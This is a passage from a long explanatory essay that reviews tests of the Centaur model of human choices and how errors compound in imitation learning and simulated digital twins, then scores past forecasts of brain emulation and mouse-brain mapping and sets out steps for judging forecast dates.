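The best-known test on new tasks is of Centaur, the model that did worse than GPT-4.1 in the Columbia mega-study. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected data from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In one common type of experiment, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better. The researchers wrote out each participant's session as text, including the instructions, what the participant saw, which keys they pressed and what they won, and called the collection Psych-101.

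They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a public language model from Meta, to predict the key presses. They added new parameters, equal to 0.15% of the existing number, and adjusted only the new ones. The training algorithm counted only errors on the human choices, not on the rest of the text.

The researchers scored the model by how much probability it gave to what people really did:

score = −average of ln(probability given to the actual choice)

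A lower score is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. Taking e^(−score) turns a score back into a typical probability, which the table gives in brackets:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Psychologists' model for that type of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants only | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Cover story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
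| Task structure | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Domain | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | – |

For the new cover story, participants flew magic carpets instead of the spaceships in Psych-101, but the underlying problem was the same. For the new structure, participants chose among three slot machines. Psych-101 has games with two machines and games with more than three, but none with three, so this was a fairly small step. The new domain was logical reasoning, with problems based on the American law-school entrance test. The rows aren't comparable because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible and how predictable people are.

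Centaur beat Llama in every row, and it also did well on six further types of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. Its advantage over the psychologists' models is harder to judge, because Binz and colleagues fitted each of those models once for all participants. Psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, and Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that using a single fit puts these models at a disadvantage.

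### Whether Centaur reads the task

A model could predict key presses from earlier ones without using the description of the experiment, because many people tend to repeat their last choice or to alternate. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the psychologists' models even when the text left out the task. They also found that Centaur did worse than those models on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

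Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. When they removed the instructions, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they removed everything except the key presses, it beat those models on two. When they replaced the instructions with one to always answer "J", Centaur mostly did not follow it. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns and does not truly understand instructions.

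The false instruction to always press J is weaker evidence than it looks. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the rest of the text showed a participant who was not always pressing J. Someone who read that transcript would also expect the participant to keep ignoring the instruction. Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using at least some of what Liu and Ding removed.

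Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test. They trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and, for eight of the models, removed parts of the text from 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, probably because the description of each trial makes most tasks clear. But when the researchers also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing on average, and worse still when given only the earlier choices.

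A model with no useful information can still match random guessing by giving every option the same probability. These models did worse than that, so the strange wording probably pushed them toward wrong predictions as well as removing useful information. Even so, the experiment is strong evidence against the idea that such models use only patterns in the key presses, at least for models trained in nearly the same way as Centaur.

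The same study is less encouraging about new tasks. On new participants in familiar experiments, eight of the models scored almost the same, between 0.509 and 0.537. On 18 new experiments, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models did clearly better. Only three of the study's 14 models beat an ordinary language model with 14 billion parameters and no training on human choices, although most of the 14 were much smaller. Adding participants to the same experiments brought steadily smaller gains. Oh and Gobet think a wider range of experiments would probably help more.

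Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the Centaur team had not answered its questions about Liu and Ding's findings by publication. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), from the same group, later responded to the critics indirectly in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a larger collection with 208,021 participants. The extra training improved its predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect. They take this as evidence of substantial generalisation. The result does show that Centaur learned something that carries over to other experiments, but not how far it relies on shortcuts in the original ones.

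Other critics gave Centaur tasks that people find hard. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested its short-term memory, and it recalled up to 256 digits, according to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*. Most people can recall about seven. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

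Some objections concern what kind of model Centaur is. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur only ever does one task, continuing a story about an experiment. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Neither point would matter if the simulated behaviour were accurate. Namazova and colleagues likewise accept that a simulator doesn't need to explain anything, and compare it to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But human memory limits affect behaviour in almost every task, including untested ones, and a model with those limits would get their effects right without having to learn them separately for each task.

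### People in general and one person in particular

Centaur models people in general, not particular individuals. Binz and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that Psych-101 neglects information about individual differences. The model's input includes a participant's earlier choices in the same session, so it can adjust its predictions partway through a game if someone plays cautiously. But Oh and Gobet note that neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 follows the same individual from one task to another. Researchers therefore can't use either collection to test whether a model given a woman's gambling choices can predict how she would divide money with a stranger.

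For their 2026 paper, Binz's group added a short made-up interview before each session, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality and education, and any available diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. The result was the same when they used only studies of development, where age is known to make a difference. The details may have added little because the text already included the participant's earlier choices, which were a better guide to how that person plays. But a twin facing a new task has no such choices to use, so it would have to rely on the kind of personal details that didn't help here.

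The paper also reports that training a raw text predictor to be a helpful assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting human choices. In Qwen models, this loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the raw text predictors kept improving. A more capable assistant is therefore not necessarily a better starting point for simulating people.

### How errors build up over many choices

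Most of these tests are easier than running a simulation. Centaur predicts a participant's fiftieth choice from their real first forty-nine, so its earlier wrong predictions don't affect the next one. A simulation that runs on its own has to continue from its own earlier choices, including any wrong ones.

Namazova and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which one slot machine pays out more often for the first 50 turns and the other does afterwards. A participant will mostly choose the same machine as on the turn before, and switch some time after the change. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will be right nearly every time, but if it plays the game itself, it will never switch machines.

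Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, though those choices came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from real participants. When Centaur played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. It also made far more errors than people do in a card-sorting test outside its training data.

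Binz's group had reported success on the same exploration game. When Centaur played alone, it earned an average of 54.12 points, against 52.78 for people, and its level of exploration also looked similar. The two groups' results don't fit together very well, but a simulation can match people's total winnings while making different choices along the way. Binz's group looked at total winnings and an overall estimate of exploration, while Namazova's looked at how often players chose the better machine as the game went on.

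Researchers in imitation learning, who train programs to copy an expert's actions, have studied how errors build up. Suppose a program learns to drive by watching a careful driver. If it drifts slightly towards the verge, it reaches a position the driver was never in, so it has no example of how to get back. That makes another mistake more likely, which may take it further from anything it has seen.

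Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. If the program has a chance ε of choosing wrongly at each step in the situations the expert meets, and the task has H steps, then

expected loss ≤ roughly the smaller of H and ε × H²

The loss counts one for each step that goes as badly as possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short explanation of the square. In the worst case, the program never recovers from its first mistake. A longer task gives it more opportunities to make that mistake and also leaves more steps to go wrong afterwards. Both grow with H, so their product grows with H². With a 1% chance of a mistake at each step, the expected numbers of bad steps are:

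| Steps | If each mistake affects only one step | If the program never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 37 |

The same paper proves that no method can avoid this growth in every case without further assumptions, but the assumptions that help are often reasonable. One is that mistakes are recoverable, as many are. A driver who misses a turning, for example, can usually take the next one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, developed a method in which the program acts, the expert says what to do in the situations it gets into, and the program trains on the answers. When mistakes are recoverable, this can reduce the growth from the square of H to being proportional to H.

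The builders of a digital twin could do the same by letting the twin run through an imaginary week, showing the nurse each situation it reached, and asking what she would do next. Her answers would give them data about situations the twin is likely to reach, which her own record might not contain. They could do it only while she was alive and willing, and her answers might differ from what she would really do.

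Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can also do better than the older bound suggests. They assume that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, one rule covers every step, and the program can represent that rule. Under these assumptions, the loss in performance need only grow in proportion to the number of steps if the program is trained to give the expert's actions high probability, as language models are. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation did not get worse on longer tasks once they adjusted for the larger rewards available.

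People don't meet those assumptions very well. They give different answers to the same question two weeks apart, and Foster and colleagues show that when an expert acts partly at random, the imitator's error sometimes unavoidably grows with the square of the number of steps. If mistakes are recoverable, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. How quickly a simulated person would go wrong therefore depends largely on whether something in the simulated world returns her to her usual behaviour. A job that starts at nine every morning might do this, as might a husband who tells her that a remark doesn't sound like her. A decision to move abroad would be much harder to undo.

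The same mechanism could produce persona drift in a chatbot, where an imitation loses its resemblance to the person over a long conversation. Each reply becomes part of the text from which the model generates the next one. If a twin of a reserved woman makes one gushing remark, that remark becomes evidence that she gushes. The interview is still in the prompt and should counteract this, but it becomes a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. To measure the drift, researchers could ask the twin the same withheld questions after 10, 100 and 1,000 exchanges and compare the changes in its answers with how much the woman's own answers vary.

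### Why an exact match is the wrong test

Even a good simulation would soon fail if it had to match every choice. Suppose a program agrees with a person on 85% of choices, and whether it is right about one choice has no bearing on the next. Its chance of matching 20 in a row is

0.85^20 ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. If its errors came in clusters, a perfect run would be more likely, but it would still be rare over a few hundred choices.

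A program that fails to match 20 of a person's answers exactly may still be a good copy, because the person would do no better. At the General Social Survey's retest rate of 79.5%, someone's chance of repeating 20 answers exactly is about 1%.

Brunet's standard of matching probabilities is fairer. Researchers could apply it by running the nurse's twin 1,000 times from the same Monday morning and counting how often each event occurs. If the twin phones the nurse's sister in 300 of the runs, the forecast for that call is 30%. Over many forecasts, events given a 30% chance should happen about 30% of the time. The forecasts also have to be better than the base model's, since a program could pass the first check by giving everyone the average rate.

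Researchers have to compare sequences of behaviour as well as single events. Suppose a man cooks every other evening and eats the leftovers in between. A program that gives him a 50% chance of cooking each evening has the right rate, but when it runs on its own it will sometimes simulate him cooking four nights in a row, which he never does. The comparison could include how long he goes without cooking or what he does after an argument.

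### When the person changes

The Fragile Families Challenge is the largest test of predicting people's lives years ahead. Its 160 teams predicted school grades poorly, and Lundberg and colleagues later investigated why. The results came out in 2020, so the algorithms are now old, but newer ones would still lack the facts that nobody recorded.

A lifelong simulation would at least receive news of later events, but it would still have to change by the right amount in response. If the nurse's father dies, the twin might not change at all, or it might act out a stereotype of grief. Zhang and Ma's twins seemed to make little use of news about the pandemic.

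The main studies so far have tested digital twins only after short delays. The Columbia researchers tested theirs within a few months of collecting people's answers. The test questions were also new, so we can't tell from the low scores how much accuracy the twins lost because people had changed.

Researchers could test whether a simulation predicts how people change or only repeats their old answers by asking the same people the same questions again. Suppose people match 80% of their own answers after two weeks and 65% after five years. A simulation that reproduced the old answers perfectly would also score 65% after five years, without predicting any change. The researchers could then give a second simulation a record of what happened to each person in those years and see whether it scores higher. To do so, it would have to predict which of the old answers each person has abandoned.

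## How past predictions of emulation and uploading turned out

Some early forecasts have now reached their target dates, though they concern brain emulation rather than language models. Two of the best documented are Henry Markram's plan to build a human brain in a supercomputer and David Dalrymple's plan to simulate a worm, and both missed their dates. Estimates of the cost of mapping a mouse's brain, however, have fallen from billions of dollars to about a hundred million.

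### A human brain by 2019

Markram, a neuroscientist at the Ecole Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, began the Blue Brain Project in 2005. Fitzgerald (2006) described its eventual goal in *Mind over matter* as a "biologically accurate software replica of the human brain".

Markram (2009) gave a date in a TED talk four years after the project began, *A brain in a supercomputer* (also circulated as *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*). He said his team had tested its method on a small part of a rodent's brain and was now scaling it up to the human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he said, and promised that if they succeeded they would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience. In the transcript he speaks of building "a brain", while Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quotes him as saying "a human brain". The difference hardly matters,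 because he opened the talk by saying his mission was to model the human brain.

Markram thought the main thing missing was a big enough computer. His team had spent 15 years cataloguing neurons from the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, and built digital models of tens of thousands of them. He said a handful of equations could describe how these cells fire and signal, and that calculating one neuron's activity took about one laptop. A column of the neocortex, a module of roughly 10,000 neurons, therefore needed 10,000 laptops, or one IBM supercomputer the size of a refrigerator.

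He put the number of columns in the human neocortex at about a million, so simulating all of them in the same detail as one would take about a million times as much computing. Computing power would have to double every six months to grow that much in ten years (2^20 is about a million), but engineers usually expected it to double about every two years. A larger machine or a simpler model could have made up part of the difference.

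He also planned to work without a map of any particular brain. He said that no two people have the same neurons in the same places, but that the general pattern of the circuits stayed the same when his team moved or swapped the simulated neurons. Even if he had met his deadline, the result would have been a simulation of a typical human brain, not a copy of any person's.

A summary printed with Markram (2012), an article in *Scientific American*, contained a more cautious forecast that by 2020 digital brains might represent the workings of "a single brain cell or even the whole brain". This forecast was very hard to get wrong because it covered everything from one neuron to 86 billion.

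In January 2013, the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project for a grant of about a billion euros over a decade. The project took over related goals from Blue Brain. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reports that the idea had many neuroscientists "in an uproar", and that the size of the budget made matters worse at a difficult time for research funding.

Even the people building brain simulations could not agree on what counted as one. In late 2009, Dharmendra Modha of IBM announced that his team had simulated a cat's brain, and won a major computing prize for the work. According to Scientific American, Markram wrote an open letter to IBM's chief technical officer calling the paper a "hoax" and accusing Modha of "mass deception".

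No simulated human brain existed by 2019. One of the Blue Brain Project's published partial models had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% as many as a rat's brain and one twenty-thousandth as many as a human's. The modellers had to make assumptions about how these neurons connect, because the largest piece of rodent brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail is about a cubic millimetre.

Schons credits the Human Brain Project with useful tools and data, and writes that several of its original goals "proved harder to reach than expected". Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* is much harsher. It calls the project's failures "notorious" and says that many people thought the proposal unrealistic at the time. It also calls the goals "ambitious yet vague", which helps explain why the two verdicts differ so much. The same results might have counted as a success if the project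 had promised only better tools for neuroscience.

Computing power turned out to be a smaller problem than data. In 2024, five years after Markram's predicted date, researchers at Fudan University ran a simulation with 86 billion neurons, but they had to guess most of the wiring. Markram had assumed that the equations were settled and that only the computer was missing, whereas Zanichelli's group now thinks the main shortage is experimental data.

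### A worm by 2020

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a person has about 300 million times as many. In 1986, after thirteen years of work, the biologist John White and his colleagues in Cambridge published a nearly complete map of the worm's wiring, which combined data from five worms. A computer could easily run 302 simple neurons, so the worm seemed an obvious first animal to emulate.

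OpenWorm, a later project to simulate the worm, has compiled a history of earlier attempts by several groups. Around 1997, researchers at the University of Oregon planned a model with a body, every neuron, every synapse and all the senses. They published four papers on parts of it but never finished the model. A project in Tokyo produced only an initial report. In 2004, a group at Hiroshima University made a simulated worm that backed away when poked on the head. But nobody had measured the strengths of the worm's connections, so the group used machine learning to find values that produced the right reaction.

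OpenWorm grew out of a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain, which the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter on 1 January 2010. A year later, he and the neuroscientist Stephen Larson gathered a team of volunteers. They released their software and data freely, held a first conference in 2013, and raised $121,000 from the public in 2014. In 2015, Larson told CNN that they were "only 20 to 30 percent of the way" to their goal.

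David Dalrymple, then a researcher at MIT, thought OpenWorm had the wrong data. Most of it came from dead worms, and he compared a wiring map to a circuit diagram with all the components erased and only the wires left. In 2011, he started a project called Nemaload to study living worms instead. He planned to use light to disturb single neurons thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded, using a statistical model to choose each new disturbance based on the results so far.

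Dalrymple expected to finish in two to three years and wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He described himself as a disciple of the futurist Ray Kurzweil and therefore prone to "ridiculously near-future dates". According to *Whole Brain Emulation*, a review of worm simulation written about ten years later, he put the chance of "a complete functional simulation" of the worm's nervous system at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by January 2020.

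Someone who judges such odds well will see a 99.8% forecast fail once in 500 times. The two figures together also show how he would have regarded a delay. He thought there was a 24% chance of missing the first date and a 0.2% chance of missing both. So if he missed the first, the chance of missing the second as well would be

0.2% ÷ 24% ≈ 0.8%

In other words, he was about 99% sure that a project already behind schedule would succeed within another five and a half years.

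Dalrymple had left by the end of 2012, according to Asterisk and *Whole Brain Emulation*, although OpenWorm's history dates the end of his project to October 2013. He later wrote that he would not have had to cancel it if he had started with $1 million. That may be true, but a forecast of the finishing date had to allow for a lack of money.

Dalrymple was largely right about the science and understood better than most people what was missing, but he was badly wrong about how long it would take to get. Using a method close to the one he had proposed, Randi and colleagues later found that the worm's wiring is a very poor guide to its signals. But in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues could report only that such methods now support "proposals" to work out how every neuron in a small nervous system responds to its inputs.

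### Where worm modelling stands in 2026

OpenWorm is still active, and its February 2026 roadmap (OpenWorm, 2026) lists a working simulation of 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles, and a soft body and surroundings made of about 100,000 particles. A standard run covers 15 milliseconds, much less time than a worm takes to complete one body wave. The developers report that the simulated worm's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of a real worm's, but they also report that their software for checking this automatically is broken.

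The roadmap also shows how small the project is. The developers estimate that the next phase, which includes repairing that software, will take about 133 hours of work, and none of its five tasks had a named owner. They aimed to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types by September 2026 and to have a worm that responds to touch by December. One measure of success for the September target is that the relations between simulated neurons match those that Randi's group measured at least 20% better. The developers give the example of a correlation rising from 0.3 to 0.36, but elsewhere in the roadmap they require more than 0.5.

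The most detailed recent alternative is BAAIWorm, a model that Chinese researchers published in 2024. It divides each neuron into many compartments and connects the nervous system to a body in a simulated three-dimensional environment, so the worm's movements change what it senses next. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin of the worm. Schons writes that the behaviour of both BAAIWorm and OpenWorm's model remains limited and often inaccurate.

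Other researchers have stopped trying to model every neuron. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) describes a model that learned the relation between a worm's neural activity and the shape of its body. Given a neural recording held out of training, it predicts how the worm moves. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, so the researchers assumed that the neurons are independent of one another once the worm's behaviour is known. The model is closer to Mitelut's neural emulators than to OpenWorm because it can predict movement without reproducing how one neuron affects the next.

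None of these models copies an individual worm. In *We Haven't Uploaded Worms*, jefftk (2014) proposed a way to test whether a simulation does. Researchers would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same signal, then scan and simulate both groups. The simulated worms should respond as their originals had learned to, and should also be able to learn new responses. The two groups would differ only in what had happened to them, so the test is a small version of the problem of copying a person. The simulations that jefftk reviewed could not have passed, because their connection strengths were fixed and were not taken from any particular worm.

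### The falling cost of mapping a mouse

Not every estimate has been too hopeful. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate of what it would take to map all 70 million neurons in a mouse's brain and the connections between them. According to Schons, the imaging would cost $200–300 million and take about five years with 20 electron microscopes. People would then have to correct the software's mistakes in tracing the neurons, which would cost another $7–21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

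Schons found the idea of brain emulation absurd on reading this, but now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. That estimate depends on newer methods: expanding the tissue, colouring the neurons, and checking the tracing with Google's PATHFINDER software. Correcting tracing mistakes made up more than 95% of Wellcome's estimate, so automating this work greatly reduces the total. Imaging would also have to get cheaper, since Wellcome's estimate for imaging alone was at least twice Schons's total.

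The $100 million is itself a bold forecast, equal to about $1.40 per neuron. In October 2025, Schons put the actual cost of mapping a mouse neuron at more than $1,000, or over $70 billion for the whole brain, so the cost would have to fall at least 700-fold to meet the forecast. The cost per neuron fell about 165-fold over some four decades, from the first worm map to recent work on zebrafish larvae, though neurons are harder to trace in some animals than in others.

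A rough calculation shows that PATHFINDER would not be enough by itself. According to Schons, it can check about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimetres, or 500 billion cubic microns, so checking all of it would take more than seven million hours. If a person had to be at the screen throughout, even a wage of $15 an hour would use up the whole $100 million. The coloured neurons would have to remove most of the remaining work, and nobody has yet shown that they can for a whole mouse brain.

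It is therefore too early to call Wellcome's estimate a mistake. Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute still expect a mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years. But any argument from the 2023 figures that mapping a mammal's brain is unaffordable already needs reconsidering, because the new methods exist and apply directly to the most expensive step.

### Forecasts that have come due and forecasts that have not

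Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, looked much further ahead than Markram or Dalrymple. They drew up four scenarios for the years to 2063, based on two uncertainties they considered especially important: whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect large amounts of data inside a living brain, and whether the people working on emulation would cooperate or compete. They judged the most likely scenario to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

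The most likely of four scenarios can still have less than a 50% chance of happening. If Eth and colleagues gave their most likely scenario 40% and the others 20% each, their judgement could be sound even if nobody has emulated a brain by 2063. They were right to worry about collecting the data. Schons thinks that recording a mouse's whole brain, neuron by neuron, may not be possible until late this century, if at all.

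Some newer forecasts give much shorter timelines. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years. Even Schons's fast schedule would not produce the brain map needed for this until about three years after that. The Allen Institute is more cautious about human brain emulation, writing that it "might happen in our lifetime".

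The table shows how these claims stood in October 2026:

| Who | When | Claim | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markram | 2009 | a human brain: "We can do it within 10 years" | 2019 | missed |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | worm finished "in 2-3 years" | 2014 | missed |
| Dalrymple | 2011 | 99.8% chance of a complete functional worm simulation | January 2020 | missed |
| jefftk | 2011 | human emulation "probably hundreds of years" away | after 2200 | not yet due |
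| Markram | 2012 | digital version of one brain cell "or even the whole brain" | 2020 | whole brain missed |
| Eth and colleagues | 2013 | most likely scenario is "one in which WBE is realized" (whole brain emulation) | 2063 | not yet due |
| Wellcome Trust | 2023 | mouse map takes up to 17 years and over $7 billion | about 2040, if work had begun at once | not yet due |
| Schons | 2025–26 | mouse map in "about five years for $100 million" | five years after work begins | not yet due |
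| Schons | 2025–26 | human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades" | no exact date | not yet due |
| OpenWorm | 2026 | simulated worm that responds to touch | December 2026 | not yet due |
| Eon Systems | 2026 | emulation of a mouse's brain | 2028 | not yet due |
| Allen Institute | 2026 | human emulation "might happen in our lifetime" | no exact date | not yet due |

### How much the misses count

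Because nobody has emulated a human brain or a worm, every forecast of a finished emulation that has come due was necessarily wrong. These forecasts gave the earliest dates, and the people who made them were probably among the most optimistic. Their failure is good evidence that they were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence against someone who chose 2063.

There are also very few of them. The misses in the table come from only two forecasters. Suppose that people like Markram and Dalrymple were right 78% of the time. The chance that two of them, judging independently, would both be wrong is

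(1 − 0.78)² ≈ 0.05

or one in 20. So by the usual standards of statistics, two failures can't even rule out that such forecasters are right three times out of four. That would be a strange thing to believe about them, but the reasons for doubting it come from neuroscience and not from the number of failures.

Markram's and Dalrymple's predictions are not a random sample. People remember Markram's ten-year prediction because a billion euros followed. *Whole Brain Emulation* explains that the review began out of frustration that worm simulation seemed stuck. If Dalrymple had finished on time, nobody would have had that reason to look up his odds. Anyone who predicted in 2009 that no one would simulate a human brain by 2019 was right, but there was little reason to write about it afterwards.

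Markram and Dalrymple were also predicting the success of their own projects. People who lead a project have to believe in it and persuade others to fund it, and they usually know their plan better than the many ways it could go wrong. Their missed predictions are therefore most relevant to forecasts by people in the same position, such as Eon Systems' two-year forecast for a mouse. Schons and the Allen Institute are less directly involved, though both want more funding for the field.

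The wording of a forecast can decide whether it counts as a miss. Dalrymple's forecast for 2020 did not specify what a "complete functional simulation" had to do. OpenWorm's roadmap lists a "First Whole-Nervous-System Simulation" among the milestones already reached, citing papers from 2018, and that label, taken at face value, would make his forecast correct. Hardly anyone accepts this, since the neurons are all identical and the simulated worm does very little. According to a note to Markram's 2009 talk, he would "soon" simulate a whole rat brain in real time, but nobody can score that forecast because it gives no date.

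A test based only on behaviour would not settle such disputes about emulation. Someone who had predicted a realistically walking virtual fly by 2026 could point to the one that Brunton's group ran on a worm's nervous system, but the group's own paper, *The digital sphinx*, calls that model "biologically meaningless".

The prediction that personal records alone will be enough to recreate someone is even harder to score. Schons claims that a language model will imitate people better the more data they give it, but sets no date and doesn't specify how good the match must become, so almost any improvement would seem to confirm the claim. Narrower versions are testable, as the study of the German panel showed. The failures of brain emulation have little bearing on this approach, which doesn't need a wiring map or recordings from living neurons.

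The two cases show how a forecaster can be misled by focusing on one missing part. Markram looked for a bigger computer and Dalrymple for a way to disturb living neurons. Others have since obtained versions of both, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain or a worm. With mouse mapping, by contrast, everyone knows what the finished map has to contain, and one step accounts for most of the cost, so a new method for that step can bring the date forward by years. Nobody yet has a complete list of the steps for a whole emulation, so solving the hardest known step may reveal others that still need to be solved.

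## How to judge a stated date

Suppose a company announces that by 2040 anyone will be able to leave behind an accurate digital copy of themselves. Nobody can yet know whether the company is right, but a reader can check in six steps how well supported the date is.

### Step 1: fix the target and the test

The announcement might mean a program that fills in questionnaires as a customer would, or one that could take her place in a marriage for twenty years. To tell which, the reader has to rewrite the claim so that an outsider could check it. One such version would be "By the end of 2040, programs built from 100 hours of recordings of people will predict their answers to new questions 95% as accurately as the people reproduce those answers when asked again." If the company rejects this version, it should be able to offer another that can be checked.

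In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) recommend rewriting predictions about artificial intelligence this way. They warn against choosing a version because it is easy to attack or defend, and note that the testable version often claims less than the original seemed to.

A forecast's exceptions also affect what would prove it wrong. On a page also called *Whole Brain Emulation*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considers it likely that people will be able to emulate brains this century, unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. If powerful AI arrives in 2035 and changes the course of events, the forecast will not have been wrong, even if nobody ever emulates a brain.

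### Step 2: list the conditions that must all hold

An accurate copy needs enough data about the person, a program that represents the right things about her, and predictions that hold in new situations. Suppose a reader puts the chances of meeting these conditions by 2040 at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. If the conditions are independent, the chance of meeting all three is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15

An estimate based only on the data would have been 60%, four times too high. Markram made a similar mistake when he based his date for simulating a human brain mainly on computing power.

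But the conditions are probably not independent. A study large enough to supply the data would also help researchers find out what the program has to represent, and would give them more unusual situations to train and test it on. Suppose that success with the data raises the other two chances to 0.7 and 0.8, and that those two don't affect each other further. Then the chance of meeting all three is

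0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.34

This is more than twice the earlier figure, although the reader's overall estimate for each condition hasn't changed. For example, the chance of getting the representation right is still 0.5 overall if it is 0.7 when the data are good enough and 0.2 when they aren't (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5).

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake by multiplying a long list of low guesses. Ten conditions with a chance of 0.7 each give a combined chance of less than 3%, but much of that pessimism may come from the length of the list. Anyone can split a condition in two, give each half 0.7, and cut its chance to 0.49 without learning anything. Estimating each chance on the assumption that all the earlier conditions have succeeded avoids this. There may also be more than one way to reach the target. If two unrelated methods have chances of 0.15 and 0.10, the chance that at least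 one works is 1 − 0.85 × 0.90, or about 24%.

If simulating a person requires three independent conditions, and each has a 50% chance of being in place by 2050, the chance that all three are is only 12.5%. For an even chance of all three, each would need a chance of about 79%. A forecaster who uses the slowest step's median date for the whole project will therefore usually be too early.

### Step 3: ask what the date rests on

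A date may rest on a trend, a plan, an analogy or an expert's opinion. A trend is useful if it measures what is missing. Armstrong and Sotala found many forecasts that put human-level AI in the year when computers would match some property of the brain, such as its number of synapses. These forecasts often included no reason to think that faster computers would be enough.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind, which is progress that comes reliably from work and money, from insight, which needs a new idea. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take, at least for projects they aren't directly involved in. Nobody can estimate well how long insight will take. Mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous nineteenth-century conjecture, even though they know exactly what they have to prove.

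In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala thought the case for brain emulation was one of the few that showed convincingly that grind, meaning sustained work without new insight, might be enough. That now seems too generous. Imaging a mouse brain is mostly grind, but the worm's wiring has turned out to be a poor predictor of its signals, and working out a neuron's activity from its structure may well take insight. A plan that includes both grind and insight needs a much wider range of dates than one for imaging alone.

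Armstrong and Sotala report, from earlier psychological research, that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly, can break them into parts, and soon learn whether they were right. An engineer who has run twenty brain-imaging projects should therefore be good at estimating how long the next will take. Her estimate of when someone will copy a human mind deserves much less trust, because she has never seen it done and has had no feedback on such guesses.

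A stated date also deserves more trust if the forecaster has a good record of clear predictions or uses a model that other people can inspect. But none of this guarantees a good forecast, as *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) shows with an example. Four leading researchers proposed a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College to make significant advances on problems such as getting machines to use language. They had relevant experience and had divided the problem sensibly, but they badly underestimated how hard it was. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in AI, criticised the field in 1965 and turned out to be right about many of its difficulties.

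Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. About 36% of them put it 16 to 25 years ahead, and predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A date in that range is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but they won't be proved wrong any time soon.

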